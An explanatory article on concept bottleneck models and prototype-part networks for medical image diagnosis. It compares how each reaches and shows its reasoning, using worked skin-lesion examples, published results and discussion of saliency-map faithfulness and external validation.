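# Concept bottleneck models and prototype-part networks for medical image diagnosis: how they differ and what clinicians can check

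## What are these networks, and what are they meant to let a clinician check?

Concept bottleneck models and prototype-part networks are neural networks that classify images and show how they computed each classification. A concept bottleneck model lists named findings with a score for each. A prototype-part network pairs parts of the new image with similar-looking parts of its training images. Both interest medical researchers because doctors usually want to know what a computer's diagnosis is based on, and an ordinary image classifier does not show this.

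An ordinary classifier takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. Most of those layers turn the pixels into a feature map, a coarser grid with a vector (a list of numbers) at each position. The bird-identification network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each holding between 128 and 512 numbers. The last layers condense the feature map into one score per possible answer, such as "melanoma" or "benign mole", and convert the scores into probabilities.

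Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores match the labels on the training images. It doesn't reward a number for tracking "irregular border" or anything else a dermatologist would recognise, so the numbers in the feature map have no names, and reading them would not tell a clinician what they represent. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to recover such names after training. They took a classifier that graded arthritis from knee X-rays and fitted simple linear read-outs from its internal numbers to ten findings that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The read-outs had an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 to 0.54 for networks trained to predict the findings from the outset. This suggests that the classifier's internal numbers contained some information about the findings, but not in a form that was easy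 to extract.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's predictions rest on sound reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, describes chest X-ray classifiers that relied on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of disease. Some pneumonia classifiers picked up traces of the portable X-ray machine. Some classifiers for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) picked up the chest drain used to treat it, so they are most likely to miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that classifiers of magnified skin photographs have also relied on artefacts.

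### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual remedy is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly influenced a prediction. It is normally computed after training. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, measures how strongly the melanoma score responds to each kind of number in the last feature map. It then adds up the numbers at each position, weighted by those responses, and enlarges the resulting grid to cover the photograph. Warm colours mark the positions that pushed the score up.

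Even a correct map of this sort shows only a location. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the evidence that the image contains a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The two heatmaps look essentially the same. Skin lesion images invite the same problem. The mole is the only thing in the picture, so one would expect a warm patch over it for both "melanoma" and "benign". From the patch, a dermatologist cannot tell whether the mole's colour, border or size drove the score, or which diagnosis a doctor would take that feature to support.

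Some saliency maps fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that describes what the network has learned should then change substantially. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, so the study does not refute saliency maps in general, though people sometimes cite it that way. But passing shows only that a map depends somehow on the network's weights, which is a low standard for a map shown alongside a diagnosis.

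### Explain, replace or validate?

Rudin concludes that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black boxes (models whose computation nobody can follow). Her central argument is that an after-the-fact explanation only approximates the original model. If the explanation matched the model in every case, the model would be redundant, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, the user can't tell whether the current case is one of those.

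Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the standard objection to them. She argues that a finite dataset usually allows many different models to perform about equally well, and that a large enough collection of good models probably includes one that people can understand. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as criminal records and credit histories. She concedes that images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing and someone first has to decide what would count as understandable. For images, she points to prototype networks that were approximately as accurate as the networks they were derived from. Koh and colleagues found a trade-off on one task but not on another. Their best concept bottleneck models graded knee X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network did (an error of 0.418 against 0.441), but on photographs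 of 200 bird species the best one misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They instead favor rigorous internal and external validation, where external validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than the source of its training data. They also caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

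A recent experiment gives their position some support. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one classifier's sensitivity for oedema, the share of true cases it caught, dropped from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked sick patients above healthy ones fairly well. The cut-off its developers had tuned at the first hospital did not work at Stanford. Comparing the classifier's output with radiologists' labels immediately reveals this kind of failure.

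Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether heatmaps could warn of individual errors. For each decision, they measured how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest, since a map that strays outside it should be suspect. They scored this warning by AUROC, here the probability that a measure ranks a random correct decision above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). When the classifiers had called a finding present, adding the heatmap measure to their own confidence never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011 at any site. For one classifier, maps concentrated on the chest accompanied wrong calls slightly more often at the original hospital, but accompanied correct calls more often in Hanoi. This is strong evidence against using heatmaps to flag errors, but it doesn't directly test Rudin's alternative, because both classifiers were black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

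Ghassemi and colleagues, like Rudin, distrust after-the-fact explanations. The open question between them is whether a model that is interpretable by design does any better for an individual patient. Validation measures average performance, so a dermatologist who knows that a classifier is right nine times in ten still does not know whether it is right about this mole. Validation also will not expose a shortcut that is present in both the training set and the test set. An interpretable model could help with both problems if its explanations accurately reflect how it reaches its predictions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified. They note that researchers had applied the phrase to attention mechanisms (components that weight the parts of an input) before later work cast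 doubt on that claim.

A hospital can demand both an interpretable design and external validation. Aktas and colleagues come close to recommending this. They see a strong argument for interpretable designs where performance is comparable, and they want external validation whatever the design. But few studies have checked the quality of explanations. Aktas and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning up to January 2021, of which 179 offered some form of explanation and one formally measured its quality. Prospective studies of whether explanations improve diagnosis are also scarce, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

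### Two ways to build the reasons in

Given a magnified photograph of a dark, uneven mole, a concept bottleneck model first scores a fixed list of concepts. These are named findings that a clinician would recognise, such as irregular streaks or a blue-white veil (a bluish area under a whitish haze). The model then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The dermatologist might read "blue-white veil: 0.9; irregular streaks: 0.7; melanoma: likely". If she thinks the veil is only a reflection from the lens, she can set its score to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. Before the model can learn the concepts, someone must choose them and usually label them in the training images.

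A prototype-part network needs no list of findings. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on photographs labelled only by species. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors that it shows to the user as patches of training images. Given a photograph of the mole, it scores how closely parts of the image resemble each prototype and adds up the evidence for each diagnosis. The dermatologist would see a box around the mole's lower edge, a patch from an earlier patient's melanoma beside it, and a similarity score. Chen and colleagues stress the advantage over a heatmap, which marks part of the image but gives the user nothing to compare it with. The dermatologist still has to work out what the two patches have in common, which might be the ragged edge or the shade of brown.

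### When an explanation looks right and isn't

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the prediction. It is plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the doctors at one clinic draw an ink mark beside any mole they already find suspicious, and a classifier trained on their photographs learns to raise the melanoma score wherever there is ink. Suppose also that the heatmap method responds mostly to edges, so it highlights the mole's ragged border. A dermatologist would find that heatmap plausible, because she would have looked at the border herself. But the heatmap is unfaithful to the classifier, since painting out the ink makes the score collapse and painting out the border barely changes it.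 A heatmap that highlighted the ink would have seemed absurd, but it would have been far more useful because it would have shown her what the score depended on.

Aktas and colleagues find plausible but unfaithful explanations more worrying, because nobody can tell them from faithful ones by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg think people in general cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better user performance with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful either. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the heatmaps reflected how the classifier reached its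 answer.

Testing faithfulness therefore requires an intervention, such as erasing the highlighted region and recording how the score changes. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, shows that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on how the experimenter alters the image. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model and set of inputs.

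"Localisation" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean how well the region an explanation marks matches the region where the finding lies, or how well it matches the region the network used. An expert can outline the first region but not the second, which is a fact about the network. In the ink example, the heatmap matches the finding but not the region the network used. Chapagai and colleagues measured localisation to the finding. On 520 findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for one classifier and 38.1% for the other, while radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The hit rate alone cannot show whether a miss occurred because the map misplaced the evidence the network used or because the network used something outside the outline.

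For any explanation that accompanies a diagnosis, then, there are four things to ask:

1. Is the stated finding present? The dermatologist can look for the blue-white veil herself.
2. Did the network use it? A score with the label "blue-white veil" might respond to the veil, or to something that tends to occur with it.
3. Did it use the marked region? A box around the mole's edge might leave out pixels that changed the score.
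4. Does the diagnosis follow from it? This is partly arithmetic, since the reported scores should produce the reported diagnosis, and partly medicine, since a real veil has to count towards melanoma by about as much as the model assumes.

A clinician can answer the first question and the medical half of the fourth from the image and her own training. The second and third require experiments on the network, which she can rarely run during a consultation.

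## How does a concept bottleneck model reach a diagnosis?

A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis in two stages, and only a short list of concept scores passes between them. In Koh and colleagues' notation, a concept predictor g converts the image x into one score per concept, and a diagnosis predictor f converts those scores into a diagnosis, so the output is f(g(x)). Since f never receives the image, two knee X-rays with identical concept scores must get the same diagnosis, however different they look.

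The function g contains nearly all of the network. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary image classifier, resized one layer to hold one number per concept, and trained each number to match its concept's label. Everything after that layer is f, which can be very small. For f, they used a weighted sum for bird photographs and a three-layer network for knee X-rays.

### One lesion, worked through

Suppose a model for skin lesions takes a weighted sum of three concept scores. An atypical network (an uneven mesh of brown lines) and a blue-white veil count towards melanoma, while regular globules (round brown clumps of similar size) count against it. For one mole, g produces the scores below, and f multiplies each by a weight learned in training.

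| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.80 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.7 | 1.5 | +1.05 |
| Regular globules | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.18 |
| Bias (the same for every patient) | | | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 1.17 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), then turns the total t into a probability. For a total of 1.17, the probability of melanoma is about 0.76.

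Suppose the dermatologist decides the bluish area is a reflection and intervenes by setting the veil score to 0. This lowers the total by 1.05, to 0.12, and the probability to about 0.53. Only f runs again, so the other two scores don't change, even if the same reflection distorted them too. If she also sees regular globules that g failed to detect and sets that score to 1, the probability falls to about 0.18.

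An intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the swelling score would then make the model's arthritis grade more accurate, even though inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give it arthritis.

The table is possible only because f is a weighted sum. If f were a three-layer network, the veil would have no fixed weight, because its effect would depend on the other scores. The dermatologist would have to change the veil's score and see how the output changed.

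### Three ways to train it

Training requires images that carry both a diagnosis and a label for each concept, but a new patient's image needs neither. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the images, and f separately learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. In use, however, f receives g's predictions, which may be wrong. Sequential training addresses this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's predictions, so that f can learn to give less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong.

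Joint training fits both parts at once. For each training image it adds up two kinds of error and minimises the total:

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here y is the true diagnosis, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between a prediction and its label. λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts relative to the diagnosis. Training with a very large λ approaches sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and its concept scores need not match the findings they are named after. At values in between, g can learn to output concept scores that differ from their labels when that improves the diagnosis. This is one cause of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the diagnosis that is not part of the named concepts.

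When the answer is a category, such as a species, the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues pass raw scores to f instead of probabilities, which makes the scores harder to correct. A raw score has no natural value for "absent", so they substituted a typically low or high one, taken from the 5th or 95th percentile of the training data. Passing probabilities makes a correction as simple as in the mole example, but it raised the joint model's error on birds from 19.9% to 22.4%.

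### The knee X-ray experiment

The medical test in the 2020 paper used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. The task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe osteoarthritis looks on an X-ray. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. Their ten concepts were bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space at various places on the inner and outer sides of the knee.

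Sequential and joint training both produced the error of 0.418 mentioned earlier, a root mean square measured in grades. Independent training did slightly worse, at 0.435, but still no worse than the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tried the ordinary network without its narrow ten-number layer, to check whether that layer had hurt its performance, but the error barely changed. So forcing the diagnosis through ten named numbers did not make it less accurate here. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images also did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them.

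This was a favourable case, though, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts were close to a complete list of what matters. The study that collected the X-rays recorded findings other than joint space narrowing only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set these findings to zero for everyone else, so some zeros mean that nobody assessed the finding, and they partly encode the grade that the model is supposed to predict.

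### Where the concept labels come from

Specialists are the most direct source of concept labels. For *SkinCon* (2023), a set of 3,230 skin photographs, two dermatologists chose 48 terms that clinicians use to describe skin disease, such as "plaque" and "ulcer", and dermatologists labelled the images with them. Checking every image for every term would take about 155,000 judgements, yet only 22 of the terms applied to at least 50 images. Rare findings also caused problems for Koh and colleagues, who dropped eight of their 18 knee findings because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them and keeping them had made the grading worse.

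Breast radiologists have a standard vocabulary, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which defines terms for a lesion's shape, margin and other features. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist label a public set of 1,875 ultrasound images with 15 such descriptors, including spiculated margins and shadowing behind the lesion. They warn that concept labels in medical datasets are often noisy or incomplete, partly because the people reading the images disagree.

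Getting labels from written reports takes less work, because radiologists already name findings in them and software can extract the names. But if a report doesn't mention a finding, the finding may have been absent or just too unimportant to mention. Harmanani and colleagues instead generate reports from labels. They use a vision-language model (a network trained on images together with text) to write a report for each training image from the radiologist's labels and a BI-RADS guideline, then train their classifier on both the reports and the labels.

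A concept predictor can also be trained without labelling the findings in each image. A dermatologist can estimate how often each finding occurs in melanomas and in benign moles, and those few percentages, called class-level priors, can replace thousands of labels. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*. For each training image, they randomly generate a list of findings from the priors for its diagnosis, and use the list to guide which concepts the network emphasises. Training also moves the average concept scores for each diagnosis towards the priors. After training, the network needs only the image.

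They tested the concept scores on PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopy images (magnified skin photographs). They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true findings a model detects with the share of its positive calls that are correct. Training on priors gave an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for training on full concept labels, which is a good result for so little labelling. But a network trained on priors could meet much of its training objective by recognising melanoma first and then reporting the findings that melanomas usually have. The concept scores would then repeat the diagnosis and give the dermatologist no independent way to check it.

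Vision-language models can also supply concept scores directly. The best known, CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. To score a mole for "blue-white veil", one compares the image's vector with the phrase's vector. This method needs no labels, but it did poorly in the same test on PH2. CLIP reached an F1 of 0.33, and the best of the four models that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tried, a version trained on biomedical images and text, reached 0.44. They suspect that the models' training data included too few medical images. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) also cautions that CLIP's concept labels can miss what an individual image shows.

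A newer approach is to ask a large general-purpose model whether each concept is present. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), labelling with GPT-4.1 took about two minutes and cost 14 US cents per concept. The paper also shows a flaw in an existing automatic method, which ties each concept to particular classes when it generates labels. With those labels, a model whose "concepts" were random words came close to black-box accuracy while using only one or two of them per prediction. Labelling each concept across all the images removed this effect and lowered accuracy for both random words and real concepts.

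Accurate diagnoses are therefore weak evidence that the concept labels are good. In *Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained a concept bottleneck model on skin photographs, once on dermatologists' concept labels and once on uncertain labels from an image-text model for dermatology. Diagnostic accuracy was 78.1% with the dermatologists' labels and 79.5% with the image-text model's.

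### Variants of the design

Most variants try to avoid the labelling or recover lost accuracy. Some change only how g computes the concept scores, so the diagnosis still depends only on those scores. For example, *MVP-CBM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes them from several layers of the image network instead of just the last, because different findings match different layers best. Other variants let additional information influence the diagnosis, so the listed concepts no longer fully explain it.

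**Post-hoc bottlenecks** convert an already trained network. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024) describe the method in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*. A separate set of images with concept labels is used to find a direction in the network's feature space for each concept. Projecting a new image's features onto those directions gives its concept scores, and a new classifier computes the diagnosis from the scores. The diagnosis still depends only on named concepts, but the AUROC on the dermoscopy set Derm7pt was 0.813, against 0.920 for an ordinary network. A hybrid version, which adds a second path from the features to the diagnosis, reached 0.859, but part of its diagnosis bypasses the concepts.

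**Label-free bottlenecks** get their list of concepts from a language model and their concept scores from a vision-language model. The diagnosis still formally depends only on the listed concepts, but it is doubtful that each score measures the concept it is named after, because vision-language models recognise clinical findings poorly. On breast ultrasound, Harmanani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.600 for a label-free model, against 0.848 for a standard concept bottleneck model trained on radiologists' labels.

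**Concept embedding models** replace each score with a vector. The network computes one vector for "veil present" and one for "veil absent", blends them according to the probability of a veil, and passes the blend to f. A vector can describe far more about the mole than whether it has a veil, so the diagnosis depends on the named concepts plus any other information in the vectors. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, embeddings detected the findings better than single scores did on all three datasets, but raised the AUROC for the diagnosis on only one.

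**Added unnamed concepts** are another way to fill gaps in the list. Wang, Hou and Chen gave their model a few extra concept scores with no labels, trained to differ from the named ones. Because f uses both kinds, the diagnosis depends partly on scores that nobody has named. Two extra scores raised the AUROC on Derm7pt from 0.909 to 0.940. On lung nodules and breast ultrasound the gain was under 0.01, well within the variation between test runs, so the model became less transparent there for very little improvement. In the version published two years later, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) draw the extra concepts from a bank compiled from medical literature, which at least gives a clinician terms to check.

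*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) discusses the general case, in which a side channel of extra neurons lets information bypass the concepts. It argues that part of the prediction then no longer rests on anything a person can understand. Instead, it proposes training the bottleneck to imitate a more accurate black box, without adding unnamed neurons. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a side channel can keep a clinician's correction from taking full effect. For example, if a dermatologist sets the veil score to zero, the side channel may still respond to the veil.

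### A model that explains itself with guidelines

MedCBR, a 2026 system by Harmanani and colleagues, predicts BI-RADS concepts and a probability of cancer. It then gives both, along with a clinical guideline, to a language model that writes an explanation in the style of a radiologist. For example, the explanation might describe spiculated and indistinct margins as highly suggestive of malignancy.

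In MedCBR, one part of the network computes the diagnosis directly from the image features, and another part computes the concepts from the same features. The diagnosis therefore does not depend on the concepts or the guideline. The language model then writes the explanation, following instructions that begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct". If a radiologist changed "spiculated" to "circumscribed", the explanation might change, but the probability of cancer would not. For this reason, Koh and colleagues excluded such parallel designs from their definition of a concept bottleneck model, so MedCBR does not meet it.

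In one failure that Harmanani and colleagues show, the classifier called a benign lesion on a mammogram malignant. The language model's explanation noted that a regular shape favours a benign reading, but still cited the obscured margins and moderate density as grounds for suspicion. On bird photographs, its output sometimes noted that the predicted features contradicted a field guide, and in one case it rejected the classifier's answer altogether. But these objections come after the classifier has given its answer, so the system is closer to a black box with informed commentary added than to a model whose reasoning one can follow.

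### What the bottleneck costs

Harmanani and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost by adding a strict bottleneck. Their comparison is one of the cleaner ones because they tested the same image network with and without the bottleneck. The table shows their result alongside two other comparisons on medical images. In all three, the concept model learned from concept labels for individual images.

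| Study | Images | Measure | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmanani and colleagues | Breast ultrasound | AUROC | 0.935 | 0.918 |
| Harmanani and colleagues | Mammograms | AUROC | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Wang, Hou and Chen | Dermoscopy (Derm7pt) | AUROC | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Wang, Hou and Chen | Skin photographs (SkinCon) | AUROC | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Wang, Hou and Chen | Breast ultrasound | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.874 |
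| Wang, Hou and Chen | Lung nodules on CT | AUROC | 0.902 | 0.898 |
| Nahiduzzaman and colleagues | White blood cells | F1 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Nahiduzzaman and colleagues | Dermoscopy (PH2) | F1 | 0.950 | 0.771 |

In most rows the difference is small, and in several it is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The choice of image network matters more than the bottleneck. On ultrasound, a concept model in the original style scored 0.848, and one built on a large CLIP network scored 0.918.

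The exception is PH2, where F1 fell by 18 points. That set has only 200 images, so a few moles can change the result a lot, but F1 dropped much further, to 0.452, when class-level priors replaced the concept labels. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this mainly to g's poor predictions of atypical pigment network and irregular dots and globules, two findings that matter for melanoma. In a bottleneck, such errors carry through to the diagnosis because f uses only the predicted concepts. A different design, which queries concepts one at a time and favours the informative ones, kept an F1 of 0.875 with the same priors. On two larger sets, where ChatGPT supplied the priors, the bottleneck scored 0.777 against 0.859 for an ordinary network on dermoscopy images, and 0.827 against 0.882 on chest X-rays.

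These comparisons deserve some suspicion because their main purpose is to promote a new model, with the standard concept bottleneck model as the baseline. Wang, Hou and Chen report an AUROC of 0.929 for the standard model on 827 images from Derm7pt. Zhao and colleagues, who selected 827 images from the same set by the same rule, report 0.819. The 0.11 difference between two versions of the same method is far larger than most of the gains that either group claims for its own design.

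In another odd result from Zhao and colleagues, their standard concept model diagnosed breast ultrasounds with an AUROC of 0.754, although its average AUROC for detecting the concepts was 0.542, barely better than guessing. The model may have relied mostly on one or two well-detected findings. The other possibility is leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the diagnosis beyond the concepts themselves.

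When doctors have labelled every image, the main drawback of a bottleneck is therefore the labelling work. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) presents a compromise between labelling everything and labelling nothing. Its model learns from whatever concept labels exist, uses class-level priors for the remaining patients, and starts f from weights that reflect prior knowledge of how concepts relate to the diagnosis. Compared with a standard concept model, with concept labels for 10% of the patients, it raised the average AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.619 to 0.741 for breast masses and from 0.650 to 0.787 for calcifications, but only from 0.597 to 0.642 for lung nodules. Diagnosis stayed close to black-box performance throughout. But at 0.642, the nodule concepts are wrong too often for a radiologist to rely on, however good the final diagnosis is.

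### Do clinical concepts help at another hospital?

Concept bottleneck models could plausibly cope better than ordinary networks with a new scanner or stain, because the look of the image changes but the meaning of a concept such as a spiculated margin does not. Koh and colleagues tested a version of this idea with birds. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint concept model 48.2%, which is still very high. Since several species share a concept such as black wings, the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and g, the part of the model that predicts concepts from the image, was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues add that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

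On medical images, the concepts alone do not reliably keep a model accurate when the images come from a new source. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) trained concept bottleneck models to classify white blood cells using eleven concepts a pathologist would recognise. They then tested the models on cells that other groups had prepared with different stains and photographed with different devices. F1 was above 0.99 on the original source, but fell to between 0.66 and 0.76 on one new set and to between 0.40 and 0.54 on the other.

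Pang and colleagues then tried to make the model weigh the concepts as a pathologist would. They asked a pathologist to rank how much each concept matters for each cell type. The red granules of an eosinophil, for example, matter more than the cell's shape. During training, they removed concepts from f's input one at a time and penalised the model if removing an important concept barely changed the prediction, or if removing an unimportant one changed it a lot.

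This raised F1 by 1 to 8 points in all twelve comparisons on the new blood cell sets, and by 1 to 4 points in all six on skin photographs from an outside collection. Many of the uncertainty ranges overlap, but a gain in all eighteen comparisons is hard to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share data. Pang and colleagues also tested random importance rankings to see whether any interference with the concepts would have helped as much. The random rankings raised F1 by about 1 point on one blood cell set and lowered it by about 2 on the other, while the pathologist's rankings raised it by about 4 on both.

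*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) pursues a similar idea using medical texts instead of a pathologist. Its model takes its concepts from these texts and pushes the weights in f to agree with known associations between findings and diseases. Neither approach addresses errors in g, which still has to recognise a red granule under an unfamiliar stain. Those errors probably explain why the best F1 on the harder set of blood cells was 0.58, even with the pathologist's rankings.

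## How does a prototype-part network reach a diagnosis?

A prototype-part network can learn from diagnoses alone, without the concept labelling that is the main burden of a concept bottleneck model. Most medical versions adapt ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues built to identify birds.

### From image to class score

ProtoPNet starts with the layers of an ordinary classifier, which turn the image into a feature map. A 7 by 7 map contains 49 vectors, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to every one of the 49. It subtracts one vector from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

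similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for identical vectors, 4.6 at d = 0.01 and 0.7 at d = 1, and it approaches zero as d grows. The similarity score is therefore not a percentage, and it changes fastest when the two vectors are close.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This maximum measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears at the best-matching position, but not how much of the image the pattern covers. A mole with one bluish patch can score as high as a mole that is bluish all over.

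For each diagnosis, the last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results to get a class score. The softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by their total.

### The mole again, with prototypes

Suppose a network has two melanoma prototypes and one prototype for a naevus, an ordinary benign mole. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and −0.5 for the other. For one photograph, the network finds the smallest distance to each prototype, shown below. The totals use unrounded figures.

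| Prototype | Distance d | Similarity | Adds to melanoma | Adds to naevus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | 0.5 | 1.10 | +1.10 | −0.55 |
| Melanoma B | 1.0 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Naevus | 4.0 | 0.22 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Total | | | 1.68 | −0.67 |

The softmax probability of melanoma is e^1.68 / (e^1.68 + e^−0.67), or about 0.91.

A dermatologist can check this arithmetic as easily as the arithmetic in a concept bottleneck model that uses a weighted sum, but the rows have no medical names. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, notes that a prototype can leave unclear whether its colour, texture or shape makes it relevant.

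The probabilities also don't show when every match is poor. If all three distances were 4.0, nothing in the mole would closely resemble any prototype, but the network would still report a 0.58 probability of melanoma because melanoma has two prototypes and naevus has one. Chen and colleagues give every class the same number of prototypes, which would make the probability 0.50. But 0.50 could also mean that the mole closely resembles both a melanoma and a naevus, so the dermatologist has to read the similarity scores as well as the probability.

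### How the network learns its prototypes

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages, which they can repeat. They begin by adjusting the image layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay at 1 and −0.5. This stage minimises a sum of three terms:

classification error + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost

The cluster cost of an image is the smallest distance between any of its grid vectors and any prototype of its own class. The separation cost is the negative of the smallest distance between any of its grid vectors and any prototype of another class, so a larger distance lowers the total. The total includes the average of each cost over the training images, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

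If the mole above were a training image of a melanoma, its cluster cost would be 0.5 and its separation cost −4.0, which is roughly what training aims for. If it were a naevus, its cluster cost would be 4.0 and its separation cost −0.5. Training would then pull some part of the image towards the naevus prototype and push the image's parts away from the melanoma prototypes.

The cluster cost counts only the nearest prototype, so a melanoma needs to match just one melanoma prototype, and the others can represent different signs. The separation cost discourages prototypes of anything that both classes share, such as normal skin.

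At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from the training images of its class, so each prototype then corresponds to a position in a real patient's image.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move little enough and the winning class leads by enough. With ten prototypes per class, as in their bird network, the required lead is at least 13.9 points. Each prototype can add up to 9.2 points at ε = 0.0001, so a bird whose head and wing closely match their prototypes might reach that lead, but a borderline mole probably would not. With two prototypes per class, the required lead would still be about 2.8 points, more than melanoma's lead of 2.35 in the example.

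The final stage trains only the last layer's weights. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on any weight between a prototype and a diagnosis other than its own, which pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues add the penalty to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". If the −0.5 weights became exactly zero and the others stayed at 1, the mole's probability of melanoma would fall from 0.91 to 0.83.

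### How the network draws the box

To show a prototype, the network runs the training image that the prototype came from through the same computation and keeps the whole grid of similarity scores instead of just the maximum. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel in the top 5% of scores. The same procedure marks the matching region in a new patient's image.

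The top 5% of scores is relative to the rest of that image, so every prototype gets a box, however poor the match. In the example, the naevus prototype would get one despite its similarity of 0.22. If the high scores fall in two distant places, the box also includes everything between them.

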